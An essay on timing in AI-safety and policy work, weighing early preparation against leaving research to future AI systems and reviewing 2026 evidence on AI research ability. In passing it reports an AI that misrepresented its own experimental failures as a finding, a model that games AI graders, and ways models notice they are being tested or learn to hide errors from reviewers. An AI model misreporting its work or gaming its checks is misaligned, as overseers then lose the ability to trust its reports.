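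A month after the election, there was still no consensus on what a law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals ranged from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence, and lawmakers hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones. Some future committee chairs were also resisting a special AI committee that might take over part of their work. Congress had missed its first opportunity, but it could still act. In September, another draft bill would probably have helped less than an agreement between the parties, which takes time to negotiate.

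### Whether preparation and fast action depend on each other

The three crises only partly support the idea that influence is concentrated in a few decisive weeks. The Cuban missile crisis was decided in weeks, but almost nobody could influence what happened. In the other two, people outside government had months to contribute. The new law came seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the debate that Coxon started was still going after 12 weeks. A team that can start within two weeks would be fast enough for many policy windows, provided it can keep working for a year.

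For laws, treaties and vaccines, slow and fast work depend on each other. The test ban talks had gone on for four years before the missile crisis, and oil spill bills had failed for 14 years before the *Exxon Valdez*. The preparation might have achieved nothing for much longer if those events hadn't happened, but because of it, officials didn't have to start from the beginning while attention was fading.

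A simple model can show how strongly each depends on the other:

chance of adoption = chance that a window opens in time × chance of getting the proposal through it

Suppose a suitable window opens in 10% of years, and a ready proposal has a 10% chance of getting through. If the deadline is ten years away and the proposal takes two years to prepare, there is a 57% chance that a window opens in the remaining eight years, so the chance of adoption is about 6%. A skilled response team that raised the proposal's chance of getting through from 10% to 30% would triple the chance of adoption to 17%, but only if someone had already prepared the proposal.

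With a deadline three years away, the same two-year proposal leaves only one year for a window to open, and its chance of adoption is 3% even with the team. If a version takes three months to draft, the chance that a window opens between its completion and the deadline is 25%, and its chance of adoption with the team is about 8%. If alarming AI incidents instead open a window in half of all years, the chances of adoption with the team rise to 15% for the slow version and 26% for the quick one. A short deadline therefore favours drafting something simple now over perfecting a plan, and frequent incidents make both versions more worthwhile.

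Fast action can replace preparation when, as with VaccinateCA, it doesn't need anyone's permission. The two kinds of work also compete for the same staff and money, even where each makes the other more valuable. A community should work on whichever it lacks, proposals or political contacts. If it has ten good proposals but nobody who knows a legislator, for example, it should hire someone who does.

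The difficulty Mogensen describes in separating spending from investment returns also arises at this scale. The months after the missile crisis look extraordinarily influential if we count only what people did in 1963, but part of what they achieved was due to diplomats who had been negotiating since 1958. Someone who started in 1963 with the same energy but none of that earlier work behind them would have had far less influence than the record of those months suggests.

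## Whether AI systems will do the research later

One reason to start slow research early is that people take so long to do it. But if AI systems can soon do years of research in weeks, a team may work until 2029 on a project that an AI system could do in a month that year. People would then do more good by working on what those systems will need from them or can't supply.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes a common form of this view, in which most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time" and most present work is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, although it describes their reasoning as having "a certain logic".

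In Cotton-Barratt's first model, a person-year of research is worth less if others will do more research before the deadline. Suppose people will do 1,000 person-years of safety research, and AI systems will add the equivalent of another 99,000. One more person-year is then worth a hundredth of what it would be without the AI systems. But this assumes that AI research adds to human research. If AI systems instead multiply what people have worked out, so that each good idea leads to a hundred times as much finished research, then 1% more ideas still leads to 1% more finished research, and a person-year today keeps its full value.

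### What people propose to put off

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use drug discovery as a clear case for waiting. If AI will soon find drugs much faster, a chemist's search by hand matters only until then. They also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology now. But they reject a general plan to make superintelligent AI safe and leave every other problem to it.

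Some problems will arrive before AI can help, such as a small group using partly developed AI to seize power. Others will arrive later, after the chance to solve them has passed. For example, the US and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, because each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one country has won the race to build it, that country no longer has a reason to share.

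Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, focuses more on what people should do instead. Companies will build the most profitable AI tools quickly, but they may be months or years late with others, perhaps including tools for verifying treaties or automating safety research. People can speed these up by collecting training data, designing tests and persuading AI companies to provide computing power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now, and that the right share could easily exceed half later. They give no calculation for the 30% figure, so it indicates little beyond how large a shift they want. Among the 1,093 AI safety staff in the 2025 headcount, 30% would be about 330 people.

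*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* applies the idea to one researcher's schedule. Suppose a large engineering project would take her seven months. She could write a detailed proposal for it, spend six months on ten small projects, and then complete the large one with AI agents in two months. She would finish a month later but have 11 projects instead of one. If the agents weren't good enough by then, she would still have the ten small ones.

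### A project with ten steps

Suppose a project has a serial depth of ten, and each step takes people a year. AI systems that work ten times as fast arrive at the end of year four. If people start now, they finish four steps by then, and the AI systems do the other six in 0.6 years, so the project ends after 4.6 years. If everyone waits, the AI systems do all ten steps in one year and the project ends after five years, so the four years of human work save about five months.

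Now suppose two of the steps can't go any faster. One is an experiment that has to follow its subjects for a year, and the other is a year of public consultation and negotiation. A group that waits will finish after 6.8 years, because the eight quick steps take 0.8 years and the two slow ones take two. The benefit of starting early now depends on when the slow steps come:

| Slow steps | Finish if everyone waits | Finish if people start now | Time saved |
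|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 years | 4.6 years | 0.4 years |
| Two, both after step four | 6.8 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| Two, one of them in the first four steps | 6.8 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Two, both in the first four steps | 6.8 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

In each row:

years saved = slow steps done early + (quick steps done early ÷ speed-up)

People should therefore start with any slow steps that don't depend on unfinished work. Governments can't approve a safety method until someone invents it, but they can agree beforehand who would inspect it and what evidence they would accept.

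The AI systems may also arrive sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Lermen (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark as giving a 60% chance that AI research will happen without human involvement by the end of that year. If the systems arrive after two years, quick steps taken before then save only about ten weeks.

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and early work is much more valuable if the real speed-up is smaller. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what participants with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models on one small task, so the speed-up over working without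 AI could be much larger. If the systems in the ten-step example were only 1.8 times as fast as people, doing four quick steps early would save 2.2 years.

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI can now solve some problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions a November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came via Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 98% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

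Epoch AI tested a different sort of work by giving six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about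 the models.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard.

Still, AI has already met the standard on one simpler task, basic chart-making. Epoch dropped it from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Other tasks could follow, so it is risky to rely on AI still having these weaknesses in 2028.

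OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows both progress and gaps. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success was uneven even in coding, which is usually easy to check. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

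People still came up with most of the ideas. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas in their part of the company's latest models. One researcher in another area said an agent had suggested important ideas. A colleague thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but he was far from sure that this would last.

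Some users already see more judgement in AI systems than Epoch did. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI. He asked it to start a business, and it considered 22 ideas, chose one and read public agendas from 201 local governments. We don't yet know whether the business will attract customers, so the example is better evidence of initiative than of judgement.

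### Which kind existential-risk research resembles

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" from "fuzzy" research tasks. Experts can reliably check crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, but may disagree about fuzzy ones, such as deciding what a paper implies.

Existential-risk research includes both:

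| Task | How people can check it | Case for leaving it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem about a safety method | A computer checks the proof | Strong |
| Build a monitor that catches misbehaving AI agents | Test it on existing agents | Strong |
| Decide whether a new AI model is safe to release | Expert judgement of indirect evidence | Weak for now |
| Decide whether AI systems have moral rights | No agreed method | Weak for now |
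| Find treaty terms that governments will accept | Ask the governments | Strong for drafting, weak for agreement |

The most important safety judgements are often fuzzy. Nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to see whether it turns on people, so researchers test weaker models or look for signs of dishonesty, then judge what the results mean for a dangerous AI. People trying to make AI more capable can usually measure whether it has improved. AI may therefore speed up their work before it speeds up safety research by as much.

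Even crisp work can depend on a fuzzy choice, such as MIRI's choice of which mathematical problems to solve. David Demitri Africa thinks AI can suggest ways to turn a safety concern into mathematics but can't yet judge whether the mathematics captures the concern. He doubts this will change within 18 months.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, and he suggests starting there. AI systems could do a huge amount of this research, and the results could help people safely automate the harder conceptual work.

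*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* doubts there will be time for AI to do this work. It expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so AI would become superintelligent before anyone settled the philosophical questions. It is equally doubtful that people could settle them within ten years, and prefers a pause. One reader objected that if people can solve these problems, AI with human-level ability can too. That seems right about ability, but people would still need to recognise AI's good answers in time.

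### Reasons not to wait

#### The interval may be short

In the ten-step example with no slow steps, a group that waits needs a year between the arrival of capable AI and the deadline, while a group that starts now needs about seven months. Greenblatt's Plan C allows two to nine months for safety work. If the interval is eight months, only the group that starts now finishes. If it is three months, neither group finishes, and both should have chosen a shorter project.

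For other dangers, the research may be needed before AI systems can do it. A vaccine project postponed until year four to use better AI would not help against an engineered virus that appears in year three.

#### Someone has to check the work

Training an AI system on human approval teaches it to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, which leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI makes mistakes a person probably wouldn't. For example, an agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

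AI systems with the same training may also make the same mistakes. If three independent studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 10%, and adding more studies with the same blind spot wouldn't reduce it.

Checking AI work carefully also takes time. Suppose people need two months to check each AI step in the ten-step project, while their own one-year steps already include checking. Each AI step then takes about three months instead of five weeks, so doing four of the quick steps early saves 13 months instead of five.

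#### Someone has to know what to ask for

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn distinguishes automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. He thought AI could already do a lot of the first but was much more sceptical about the second. A company that has spent a year working out how to test its models for scheming can give that process to a better AI system on the day it arrives, while a company that has only waited must first work out what it wants tested.

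Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what its user wanted. It is also good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, so having a second AI check its work may not fix the problem.

### What changes for each kind of work

AI could greatly shorten the time it takes to write a book, but not the time it takes to publish it and find readers. Officials may also learn too slowly to catch up once AI research accelerates. Foundational writing that helps them understand the problem beforehand therefore keeps much of its value. But a survey of existing research loses most of its value if an official can soon ask an AI system for a better one.

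The prospect of AI systems doing research later affects basic research the most. Researchers should usually put off large engineering projects whose results are easy to check, unless they need the results before better AI arrives. They should start slow experiments now and work on how to judge research done by AI. They can also keep their working notes and records of mistakes, which Forethought suggests using to train AI research systems.

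Africa recommends that field-building funders stop paying for people who mainly carry out projects and instead fund researchers who are good at choosing them. But people usually learn to choose projects by carrying some out. If the field stopped training beginners, it could later run short of people able to check what AI produces. At OpenAI, recorded staff time on safety grew by 77% between January and September, even as researchers used agents far more. Training programmes should probably spend more time on directing and checking AI work, but there is no sign yet that the field needs fewer people.

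AI will let rapid-response teams produce forecasts and draft emergency rules much faster, so drafts written years ahead will become less valuable and permission to use AI will become more valuable. Forethought points out that British and American civil servants who work on sensitive subjects can't easily use the most powerful models. A team could help a ministry approve a secure system and practise with it before an emergency. Contacts and legal arrangements will matter as much as before. Building its warning model faster, for example, wouldn't have solved Epidemic Forecasting's problem with the grant.
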